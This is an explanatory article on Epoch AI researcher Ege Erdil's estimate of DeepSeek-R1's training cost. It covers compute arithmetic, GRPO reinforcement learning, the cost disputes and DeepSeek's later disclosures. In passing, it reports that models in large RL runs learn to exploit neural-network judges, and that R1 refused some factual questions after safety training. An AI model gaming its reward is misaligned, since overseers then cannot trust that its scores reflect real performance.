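# Epoch AI's estimate of what DeepSeek-R1 cost to train

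## What DeepSeek-R1 was and why its cost was disputed

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. It scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics, coding and science, and its release set off an argument about how much DeepSeek had spent to train it. In early 2025 Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, used DeepSeek's published papers to estimate how much computing the training needed and what that computing cost. Erdil put the cost at about $5 million for the base model and about $1 million for the further training that turned it into R1. Both figures cover only the chip time of the training runs, not salaries, overheads or earlier experiments.

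Epoch AI is a research organization that works "to understand the trajectory of AI" and to inform decisions about it, according to its director, Jaime Sevilla. Erdil's post appeared in Epoch's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, which carries opinionated commentary that Epoch does not necessarily endorse. The estimate is strictly Erdil's, though people often call it Epoch's. Erdil left soon afterwards, and in April 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do jobs.

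### How training turns into dollars

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a short word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of them. The result is called a base model.

The cost of that stage can be estimated from the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it requires. Each token takes about six FLOP per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. A small model with 1 billion parameters trained on 15 billion tokens would therefore need 6 × 1 billion × 15 billion, or 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second would take 25 hours at that speed, but real chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or other chips. If a quarter of the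 peak speed goes into useful model computation (a share called utilization, or MFU), the job takes 100 hours. At $2 an hour per chip, it costs $200. Ten chips at the same utilization would finish in ten hours and also cost $200, so estimates of this kind count GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

R1 and its base model have 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. Their mixture-of-experts design divides much of the network into small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. In R1, as Erdil describes it, each token goes through one expert that all tokens share and 8 of 256 others. A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would need about 18 times as much arithmetic.

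The chips were H800s. Nvidia developed them for the Chinese market to comply with the American export rules of October 2022, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The H800 has slower connections to other chips than Nvidia's H100. The United States restricted the H800 too in October 2023, so Chinese companies could buy it legally for about a year.

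### From the base model to R1

R1 is a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek built it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In December 2024, the company had released V3, a general-purpose chat model made from the same base. R1 has the same architecture as V3 but differs in the training that followed the base model.

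Most of that training was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question many times. It then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, each correct answer scores +1 when two out of four are correct, and about +1.7 when only one is. The algorithm therefore reinforces correct answers more strongly when they are rare. Other methods train a second model, usually as large as the first, to predict the expected score. GRPO doesn't need this second model, and DeepSeek said it chose GRPO to reduce training costs.

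DeepSeek first applied this method directly to V3-Base to produce R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the two models, describes rewards that came mainly from fixed rules, which checked whether the final answer matched the known solution, whether the code passed its tests, and whether the model put its working between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because models in large RL runs learn to exploit it. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over thousands of training steps. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Longer answers make RL more expensive because the model has to generate every token during training.

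R1-Zero's output, however, was hard to read and mixed languages within a single answer. To get a usable product, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and applied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on a fixed set of example answers. The examples were a small "cold-start" dataset of several thousand long worked solutions. Some were R1-Zero outputs in a readable format, and others came from prompting models for detailed answers. Human annotators cleaned up the results.

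DeepSeek then ran a second round of RL, similar to the first but with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It found that this reward lowered performance slightly but kept it for readability. The company used the resulting model to write solutions to a large set of problems, discarded the incorrect ones, and kept about 600,000. It added about 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions and other general tasks, partly from the data it had used for V3. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on these 800,000 samples for two passes. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of how the model reasons, points out that this step starts again from the base model. Anything R1 retained from the earlier rounds of RL therefore came through the examples they had produced.

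The last stage was another round of RL, this time for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. DeepSeek still used rules to score mathematics and code, but used reward models trained on human preferences to score general conversation. The helpfulness score covered only the final summary, while the harmlessness score covered the whole response, including the reasoning.

Erdil's account ends with the 800,000 samples and omits this last stage. The omission does not invalidate the estimate, since Erdil rounded loosely and said that $1 million was about equally likely to be too high or too low. But the stage did affect R1's performance. R1 scored 63.7 on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, below V3's 68.0, which DeepSeek attributed mainly to R1 refusing some questions after safety training. DeepSeek reported that R1 could have scored above 70 without that training.

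### How R1 compared with o1

The cost mattered because it seemed to have paid for a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, the model to match in early 2025. DeepSeek published scores for R1 and o1 on 11 measures.

| Benchmark | What it tests | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2 | **79.8** |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 96.4 | **97.3** |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent coding problems | 63.4 | **65.9** |
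| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 48.9 | **49.2** |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 90.2 | **92.2** |
| Codeforces, percentile | Competitive programming | **96.6** | 96.3 |
| Codeforces, rating | Competitive programming | **2061** | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | **61.7** | 53.3 |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | **91.8** | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | **75.7** | 71.5 |
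| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | **47.0** | 30.1 |

o1 was ahead on 6 of the 11. Two of those six are the same programming contest measured in two ways, and counting Codeforces once makes it five each. The margins tell more than the count. R1's leads are all of 2.5 points or less, and its lead on AIME amounts to a fraction of one problem, while o1 was more than 8 points ahead on code editing and almost 17 ahead on factual questions. DeepSeek also took o1's scores from official reports, because it had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China, so the two sets of numbers do not come from one common test. Erdil thought o1 probably still the better model overall, given that laboratories tend to publish the benchmarks that flatter their own work, but judged the two comparable for most uses. DeepSeek was also charging about a thirtieth of OpenAI's price per token of output.

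### How V3's bill became the cost of R1

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the full training cost of V3, the model that preceded R1, at $5.576 million. It assumed a rental price of $2 per H800-hour and stated that the figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments. When R1 came out a month later, DeepSeek gave no figure for the additional RL, so readers who wanted to know what R1 had cost used the V3 figure.

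By the end of January, the base model's cost was being attributed to R1. An essay by Jasmine Sun, which csloh (2025) reposted in *RELATED VIEWINGS* on January 31, described R1 as a reasoning model that "supposedly cost only $5.6 million to train". Erdil complained that public discussion of R1 frequently confused pre-training with reinforcement learning, and took care to separate the two. More than a year later, *The Institutional Scaling Law* (2026) still gave R1's training cost as "reportedly under \$6M". An opposite error appeared in September 2025, when DeepSeek disclosed that the training on top of the base model cost $294,000, and heise online's *Deepseek-R1* reported this as the cost of training R1, leaving out the base model.

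If Erdil is right, V3-Base and the RL together cost around $6 million, so people who quoted $5.6 million for R1 in January were nearly correct by accident. The larger mistake was to treat the cost of a final training run (the run that produces the released model) as the cost of developing the ability to do one. CSET estimated that DeepSeek had probably spent closer to $1 billion, including its stock of chips and its earlier research.

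Investors reacted within days. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reported that Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday, January 27, and that the company lost close to $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then. Fortune (2025) also reported drops of over 19% for the chip designer Broadcom, more than 15% for the American-listed shares of the manufacturer TSMC, and nearly 8% for TSMC's supplier ASML. The $5.6 million figure looked startling next to Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers that OpenAI and its partners had announced less than a week earlier.

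The cost figure can hardly have been the only cause of the fall, since DeepSeek had published it in December. By late January, the figure had become associated with a model near o1's level, and DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's App Store. CSET attributed the fall to a bet that more efficient models would need fewer chips, and noted in February that Nvidia's shares had mostly recovered.

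### The charge that DeepSeek had understated its costs

Some people instead concluded from the gap between $5.6 million and American budgets that the number was false. Erdil described this as the most notable controversy around the release and called the charge implausible, but didn't name anyone who had made it. One prominent skeptic was Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. He told CNBC on January 23 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips and couldn't talk about them because of American export controls. DeepSeek would have had a motive to conceal such chips, since the H100 had been under export control since its launch and any that DeepSeek owned would probably have been smuggled.

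Estimates of DeepSeek's stock varied. CSET cited Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who put it at no fewer than 20,000 Hopper chips, half of them H100s and half H800s. Either number is far above the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported for V3, but neither contradicts it. A company with tens of thousands of chips can train one model on 2,048 of them and use the rest for experiments and for serving customers. To show that the reported cost was false, a critic would have to show that the final run used more chips, or ran for longer, than DeepSeek stated. Erdil's arithmetic can test that claim, because the size of the model and the amount of training data roughly determine how much computing the run required.

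Media reports in January suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) explains that this method could have improved the model with fewer resources. If DeepSeek did use it, OpenAI would have borne part of the expense of R1, but DeepSeek's count of its own GPU-hours could still be accurate.

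## Checking the $5.3 million pre-training figure, and what it leaves out

DeepSeek divided the chip time behind V3 into three stages in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, and priced every H800-hour at $2.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training of the V3 chat model | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
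| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Erdil's post for Epoch AI covers pre-training. DeepSeek said that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million GPU-hours, which cost $5.3 million at $2 an hour. The number of hours exactly matches DeepSeek's own total, so DeepSeek probably did the same multiplication instead of adding up logged hours. If so, its total may omit time lost to hardware failures, though the company reported that it never had to roll the run back.

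The cost of R1's base model should also include context extension, which DeepSeek did before any post-training so that the model could handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens instead of 4,000. This stage covered only about 126 billion tokens, but each token took over five times as much chip time as in ordinary pre-training. Erdil left the stage out, and including it would raise the base model's cost by about 4%, to $5.57 million.

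The cost also depends on the assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a later Epoch study, used a range of $1.50 to $3 for the same kind of chip. At those prices, the same pre-training hours would cost $4 million to $8 million.

### Checking the hours against the arithmetic

Erdil checked DeepSeek's reported hours by estimating how much computation the training run required and comparing it with how much the chips could have done in that time. Erdil needed this check because multiplying DeepSeek's numbers together can't show whether the hours are accurate.

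The estimate uses the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, counting only active parameters, as Nvidia's engineers do in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). The six are a multiplication and an addition in each of three steps: making the prediction, passing the error back to the previous layer, and working out how the parameter should change. V3-Base therefore needed

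6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which Erdil rounded to 3 × 10²⁴. Erdil took the peak speed of an H800 to be 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, the chips could have done at most 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations in 2.66 million hours, so the run used about 23% of their capacity.

People who doubted DeepSeek thought it had reported too few hours. If it had, the implied utilization would be implausibly high, because the chips would have had to do the same arithmetic in less time. Utilization of 23% is unremarkable. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s, and with Erdil's peak speed that range implies a cost between $3.5 million and $8.1 million. The check is too coarse to confirm $5.3 million precisely, but it makes a large understatement hard to believe. If the same run had cost $50 million, DeepSeek would have used just over 2% of its chips' capacity.

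The check still depends on DeepSeek's description of the run. Anyone can verify the model's size, because DeepSeek released the model. Erdil calculated from the published configuration file that the selectable experts, 256 in each layer, hold 653 billion of the 671 billion parameters. Outsiders can't verify the number of training tokens this way. Erdil considered 14.8 trillion reasonable for a model of this scale, but a report that halved both the tokens and the hours would pass the same check.

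### DeepSeek's own utilization figure

Erdil assumed that DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the H800, which plugs into a standard server slot. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a May 2025 DeepSeek paper about hardware, Zhao, Deng and colleagues wrote that the company used the faster SXM version.

The peak speed also depends on the number format. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits. The more common BF16 format uses 16 bits and in theory runs at half the speed. An SXM chip's peak is about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in BF16 and 1.98 × 10¹⁵ in FP8. Using the higher FP8 peak lowers Erdil's 23% to 17%.

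Zhao and colleagues, however, reported a utilization of 39% or 44%, depending on how they counted attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. They measured against the BF16 peak, even though most of the work was in FP8. The different figures are compatible with the same number of hours:

| Peak speed assumed (operations per second) | Arithmetic counted | Utilization |
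|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10¹⁵ (PCIe, FP8; Erdil's assumption) | 6 FLOP per active parameter | 23% |
| 1.98 × 10¹⁵ (SXM, FP8) | 6 FLOP per active parameter | 17% |
| 0.99 × 10¹⁵ (SXM, BF16) | 6 FLOP per active parameter | 35% |
| 0.99 × 10¹⁵ (SXM, BF16) | Attention to earlier tokens included | 39% |
| 0.99 × 10¹⁵ (SXM, BF16) | Full attention matrix included | 44% |

Erdil's rule gives 222 billion FLOP per token, while DeepSeek counted about 250 billion because it included attention. Neither peak chip speed is exactly right for this run because DeepSeek kept attention and some other sensitive operations in higher precision. Erdil's assumption about the chips was therefore wrong, but correcting it strengthens the conclusion that the run did not need extraordinary efficiency.

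The hardware paper also gives a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, or 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, as DeepSeek had reported. An outside measurement by Nvidia's engineers is more persuasive. They ran V3's architecture on 1,024 H100s, which match the H800 in arithmetic speed, and processed 1,412 tokens per second on each chip. That is about 197,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, within 10% of DeepSeek's figure. At that rate, the whole pre-training run would take 2.9 million GPU-hours and cost $5.8 million. The benchmark had some advantages over a real run, since it forced tokens to spread evenly across the experts and used communication software that DeepSeek had since released. But unlike Erdil's check, it doesn't rely on a guess about utilization.

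Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, separately estimated 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. The close agreement is partly luck, because Press counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation, which lowers the total, and assumed that most training used inputs of 32,000 tokens instead of 4,000, which raises it.

### Why the run was not cheaper

Erdil thought the real puzzle was "not why it was so cheap but why it was so expensive". At 40% of the peak speed Erdil assumed, the same arithmetic would have cost about $3 million. Erdil's explanation for the higher cost was the time needed to move data between chips.

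DeepSeek spread the 256 experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, with four experts on each chip. When a token reaches one of these layers, the system has to send it to the chips that hold its eight experts and then collect the results. At that point the token is a list of 7,168 numbers. Erdil assumed two bytes per number and eight copies per token, repeated in 58 layers for all 14.8 trillion tokens:

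2 bytes × 8 × 7,168 × 58 × 14.8 trillion ≈ 10²⁰ bytes.

InfiniBand, the network between the servers, can deliver about 50 gigabytes per second to each chip. At that rate, 2,048 chips would need about 11 days to receive the data if all of it crossed the network. That counts only sending the data out while the model makes its predictions. The results also have to come back, and both transfers repeat when the system passes errors backward through the model. Erdil estimated that all these transfers could easily take longer than the entire 55-day run.

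DeepSeek's first remedy was to have its chips compute and communicate at the same time. It says they would otherwise have spent about as long communicating as computing. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs two groups of tokens so that a chip can work on one while data for the other is in transit.

The second remedy was to keep more of the traffic inside each server, where a connection called NVLink joins the chips. NVLink gave DeepSeek about 160 gigabytes per second, roughly three times the speed of InfiniBand. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts in at most four of the eight servers. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then carries copies to the other chips there. This cuts the traffic in Erdil's estimate by at least half. DeepSeek also sent outgoing tokens in FP8, at one byte per number, which halves it again. Together, these reductions would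 cut Erdil's 11 days to less than three.

The H800's slower links made the job harder. Its NVLink bandwidth is 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 on the H100. Zhao and colleagues explained that DeepSeek compensated with eight InfiniBand adapters per server, and avoided splitting individual matrices across chips during training because that method relies heavily on NVLink. But communication between servers is a bottleneck on unrestricted chips too. Nvidia's engineers found that it would take up nearly half of each training step on H100s if they did not speed it up and overlap it with computation.

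Besides communication, the small size of V3's experts reduced efficiency. The chips handle many small matrix multiplications, which keep them less busy than a few large ones. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for Meta's Llama 3 405B but under 50% for V3. DeepSeek also lost about two seconds of every 20-second training step while chips waited for one another.

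### The comparison with Llama 3

Another reason to doubt the figure of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP was that V3 seemed too good to have been trained with so little computation. Meta's Llama 3 70B took around twice as much and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Erdil answered that algorithms had improved. Llama 3 70B lacked many of V3's architectural innovations, and Erdil suspected that DeepSeek also had better training data.

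The contrast is even greater with Meta's largest model of the time, Llama 3 405B. It took 30.8 million GPU-hours, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, more than 11 times as many as V3's pre-training. In DeepSeek's tests of the base models, V3-Base scored 61.6 to Llama 3.1 405B's 49.0 on the MATH benchmark and 64.4 to 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Llama did better on some tests, including a reading comprehension exam where it led 56.8 to 51.3.

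Most of the difference in chip time arises because Llama 405B uses all its parameters for every token, so each token takes about ten times as much arithmetic as in V3. V3 has many more parameters than it uses for any one token, so computation alone is a poor guide to how well it should score.

The evidence for V3's other innovations is more mixed. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict an extra token ahead. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, this raised the score on the coding benchmark HumanEval from 44.5 to 53.7 but lowered the score on MMLU from 67.5 to 66.6. DeepSeek had also increased the share of mathematics and code in its data, which may account for part of V3's lead over Llama in those subjects, though its widest leads were on standardized exams and on Chinese tests of academic knowledge. Erdil's explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.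 The objection does not affect the FLOP count, which is calculated from the model's size and the amount of data, not from its scores.

### The spending outside the final run

Neither DeepSeek's figure nor Erdil's includes the cost of experiments, some of which DeepSeek describes in its own report. To test two of V3's features, the company trained four models with about 229 billion parameters on more than 500 billion tokens each, and four smaller ones on 1.33 trillion tokens each. By the rule of six, these eight runs needed about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 11% of the computation in V3's pre-training. At the same efficiency, they would have cost nearly $600,000, and DeepSeek may have run other tests that it didn't publish.

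Interconnects estimated that the pre-training experiments for V3 probably used two to four times the reported computation, which would add $11 million to $21 million at DeepSeek's price. The estimate is based on AI laboratories' common practice of testing ideas in many small runs, not on any records from DeepSeek. The same article put the whole company's annual running cost closer to $500 million.

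On January 31, 2025, SemiAnalysis published much larger cost estimates in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). It estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. About 20,000 were H800s and H100s, and DeepSeek had orders for many more H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell in China. SemiAnalysis put the servers' cost at about $1.6 billion and their operating cost at $944 million. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created and financed it, and the two used them for trading and serving customers as well as for research and training.

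Patel and colleagues called the widely quoted $6 million "wrong" as a total cost, and compared it to quoting the price of one component as the price of a whole product. They did not dispute the number of GPU-hours. They estimated what it costs to own the equipment of a company like DeepSeek, while Erdil estimated what it would cost to rent enough of that equipment for one run. In a year, 50,000 chips provide 438 million GPU-hours, and V3's pre-training took 0.6% of that. Adding the two amounts would count some of the hardware cost twice, because a rental price already includes a share of what the owner paid for the hardware.

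Denain and Wu tried to estimate how much three other developers spend on research for every dollar they spend on final runs. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research and development computing when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, each over 12 months. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train the models that each company released about a quarter later, converted the FLOP to dollars using ranges for price and utilization, and compared the results with the disclosed spending. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate that compared about $500 million of final runs with $5 billion of research and development computing in 2024.

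Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. All three percentages are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models. Z.ai's disclosure covers only the computing it bought from outside suppliers, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. The OpenAI figures come from investor documents that journalists saw in September 2024 and include projections for the rest of that year.

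If V3's $5.576 million were the same share of DeepSeek's spending on research and development computing, that spending would total between $25 million and $58 million. This is only an illustration, because the percentages cover everything a company worked on over a year, including models it never released, and cannot give the cost of developing V3 alone. DeepSeek might also fall outside the range. A company that follows the leaders can skip some of their failed experiments, which would raise the share that goes to final runs, but DeepSeek also developed much of V3's architecture itself. According to Patel and colleagues, its method for reducing the memory that attention needs took a team several months to develop.

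## Estimating the cost of the reinforcement learning, and what DeepSeek later disclosed

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper described the reinforcement learning method but left out the GPU-hours and some of the settings that determine how much text the model has to generate. Erdil therefore estimated the amount of computation first and then converted it to dollars. DeepSeek published the missing settings and the cost eight months later, so each of Erdil's assumptions can now be compared with the real value.

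### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), its paper on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. In each training step, the model writes a group of answers to each question in a batch, and the algorithm scores every answer relative to its group. Wrong answers usually score below zero. For example, if 4 answers out of 16 are correct, each wrong one scores about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the scores are identical and give the model nothing to learn from.

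Finally, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. To keep the model from changing too fast, it gives no extra credit for moving an answer's probability past a set limit, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest version, because thousands of training steps can take a model far from where it started.

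DeepSeek later compared GRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the widely used method that needs a second model to predict scores. It ran both on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at its usual settings but came close to GRPO after tuning. GRPO's advantage was therefore mainly its lower cost, partly because it had fewer settings to tune.

### Erdil's formula

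The computation depends on how many tokens the model writes and how much arithmetic each token takes. In the Epoch AI post, Erdil multiplied six quantities:

steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × 37 billion active parameters × 8 FLOP

Erdil used 8 FLOP instead of the 6 for pre-training because prediction takes more arithmetic when the model is writing. V3 keeps a compressed record of earlier tokens, which saves memory but requires extra arithmetic every time the model adds a token. Erdil calculated that at a length of about 4,000 tokens, attention to that record takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model, which doubles the arithmetic for prediction from 2 FLOP to 4. The update still takes about 4, because the model then processes the whole answer at once, which makes it practical to decompress the record.

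If the algorithm made several updates from the same answers, each extra update would take 6 FLOP, since the model would not have to generate the answers again. DeepSeek had made only one update per batch in DeepSeekMath. Erdil assumed the same for R1, so the estimate has no term for extra updates.

The figure of 8 is probably a little low. DeepSeek's RL software also runs the reference model over the finished answers, and it has to repeat the forward pass during training before computing gradients. Those two passes add about 4 FLOP. Erdil's allowance for attention is generous, though, because a token halfway through a 4,000-token answer has only 2,000 tokens before it. A fuller count would be around 11, a small correction compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

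| Input | Erdil's value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | Graphs in the January R1 paper |
| Tokens per answer | 4,000 on average | Graph of R1-Zero's answer length in the same paper |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | Borrowed from *DeepSeekMath* |
| Answers per question | 64 | Borrowed from *DeepSeekMath* |

These values imply 524 million answers and about 2.1 trillion tokens. Multiplying the token count by 37 billion and by 8 gives 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which Erdil reported as 6.1 × 10²³. That is a little under a fifth of the computation in V3's pre-training. If the chips ran at 23% of their peak speed, as they had during pre-training, the work would take about 490,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1 million.

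Erdil called the two borrowed values the biggest source of uncertainty, and thought 512 questions per step was quite plausible, which would halve the estimate. A larger ambiguity comes from DeepSeekMath, which describes sampling 64 outputs for each question and using a "training batch size" of 1,024, without specifying whether that number counts questions or answers. Erdil took it to mean questions, which makes 65,536 answers per step. If it meant answers, each step would have only 16 questions, and the total would fall by a factor of 64, to about 33 billion tokens and 10²² FLOP. That would cost about $15,000 at pre-training efficiency.

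### The cross-checks

Erdil tested the estimate in two ways, first by checking whether the model could have generated its answers in a reasonable time. The model can generate many answers at once, but it has to produce the tokens of each answer in order, and each training step has to wait for the one before. With 8,000 steps of 4,000 tokens, that makes 32 million tokens in sequence. DeepSeek was serving R1 to customers at about 50 tokens per second, so the sequence would take 7 to 8 days. Erdil noted that DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would need roughly as long to do the arithmetic at pre-training efficiency, which works out to 10 days.

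The other check used DeepSeek's prices. At V3's original price of $1.10 per million output tokens, a customer would pay $2.2 million for 2 trillion tokens. Erdil treated this as an upper limit on what it cost DeepSeek to generate them. At the discounted price of $0.30, the same tokens would cost about $600,000. Erdil considered that roughly consistent with the $1 million estimate, since the price does not include the cost of updating the model.

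The checks could test whether the chips would work efficiently enough, and Erdil concluded that they would. For RL to cost as much as pre-training, utilization would have to fall to around 5%, which Erdil considered unrealistic. Neither check could have exposed a mistake in the borrowed values. The time check leaves out the number of answers per step, because the model writes them in parallel, and the price check starts from the same 2 trillion tokens as the estimate.

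The $1 million covered only R1-Zero's training. Erdil judged the later fine-tuning on 800,000 examples to be negligible. At 8,000 tokens each, the examples contain 6.4 billion tokens, less than a two-thousandth of V3's pre-training data. Assuming that the second round of RL cost as much as the first would double the figure, but Erdil decided against this because the batch size might be too high and the second round's cost was unknown. The final estimate for everything after V3 therefore stayed at $1 million.

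### What DeepSeek disclosed in September 2025

On September 17, 2025, DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed version of its paper in Nature, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The supplement includes a table of training costs, and DeepSeek repeated the table in its revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper. The company again assumed a rental price of $2 per H800-hour.

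| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero's training ran on 512 chips for about 198 hours, and R1's ran on the same number for about 80 hours. The table has no separate line for fine-tuning V3-Base on the 800,000 examples, but Erdil was right that this step added little to the cost. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, so two passes over them would cost about $3,000 at pre-training efficiency.

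The total leaves out experiments, as V3's did. DeepSeek said that it first tried its methods on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model using Nvidia A100 chips, but did not say how many GPU-hours that took. RL experiments can easily cost more than the run they prepare for. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study of how to make RL results predictable, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the much newer GB200 chip. Each test of a single component took 16,000 GPU-hours.

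DeepSeek also disclosed the settings that Erdil had to guess. Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions with 16 answers each. DeepSeek called this a "batch size of 512", counting answers rather than questions. If it used the term the same way in 2024, Erdil misread DeepSeekMath. The run lasted 10,400 steps, and DeepSeek limited each answer to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 after that.

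DeepSeek did not publish the number of tokens generated or the FLOP used. The figures for both in the comparison below come from putting the disclosed settings into Erdil's formula and assuming an average answer of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The lower value is Erdil's average for the whole run, and the higher one is about what R1-Zero had reached by the end of the graph Erdil used.

| R1-Zero's training | Erdil's estimate | From the disclosure |
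|---|---|---|
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Tokens | 2.1 trillion | 21 to 43 billion |
| FLOP | 6.1 × 10²³ | 0.6 to 1.3 × 10²² |
| GPU-hours | About 490,000 | 101,000 |
| Utilization | 23% | About 1% to 2% |
| Cost | About $1 million | $202,000 |

The model wrote about a hundredth as many answers as Erdil had estimated. Even if every answer had been the maximum length, the total would have been 0.21 trillion tokens, a tenth of Erdil's estimate. With realistic lengths, the computation was 50 to 100 times smaller than estimated.

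### Why the dollar figure was much closer

Erdil's cost estimate for R1-Zero was only about five times too high, although the error in computation was much larger. The $1 million estimate for all the stages after V3 was 3.4 times the disclosed $294,000. Erdil had also assumed that the chips would work 10 to 20 times as efficiently as they did, which partly offset the overestimate of computation.

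The accuracy of Erdil's cost estimate depended on this cancellation. If Erdil had read DeepSeekMath as using 1,024 answers per step instead of 1,024 questions, the compute estimate would have been about 10²² FLOP, which is inside the range calculated from the disclosure. But at 23% utilization, the cost estimate would have been $15,000, which is 13 times too low.

The utilization of 1% to 2% is based on Erdil's peak speed and count of 8 FLOP. Counting 12 FLOP would still leave utilization below 4%. Each chip processed about 60 to 120 tokens per second on average, compared with about 1,500 in pre-training.

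Generating text uses chips inefficiently because the model adds one token at a time to each answer, and the chips have to read the parameters from memory for every round of new tokens. The chips make better use of each read when they work on many answers together. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at once, or 16 for each of the 512 chips, but the number in progress fell as the shorter ones finished. After each phase of a cycle, the software also moved the models out of the chips' memory to make room for the next phase.

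Waiting for the longest answers probably also added a lot to the cost. DeepSeek split each set of 8,192 answers into 16 updates, so the whole run needed only 650 rounds of generating answers. That left about 18 minutes per round, including the training. At the 50 tokens per second that Erdil assumed, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. If one answer in every round had reached the length limit, generating answers at that speed would have taken 143 of the run's 198 hours. DeepSeek sped up the longest answers by having the model guess several tokens ahead and then check the guesses. Erdil's time check didn't account for this wait because it used the average answer length, but a round can't end until its longest answer is finished. The real run took just over eight days, which is close to Erdil's estimate of 7 to 8 only by coincidence.

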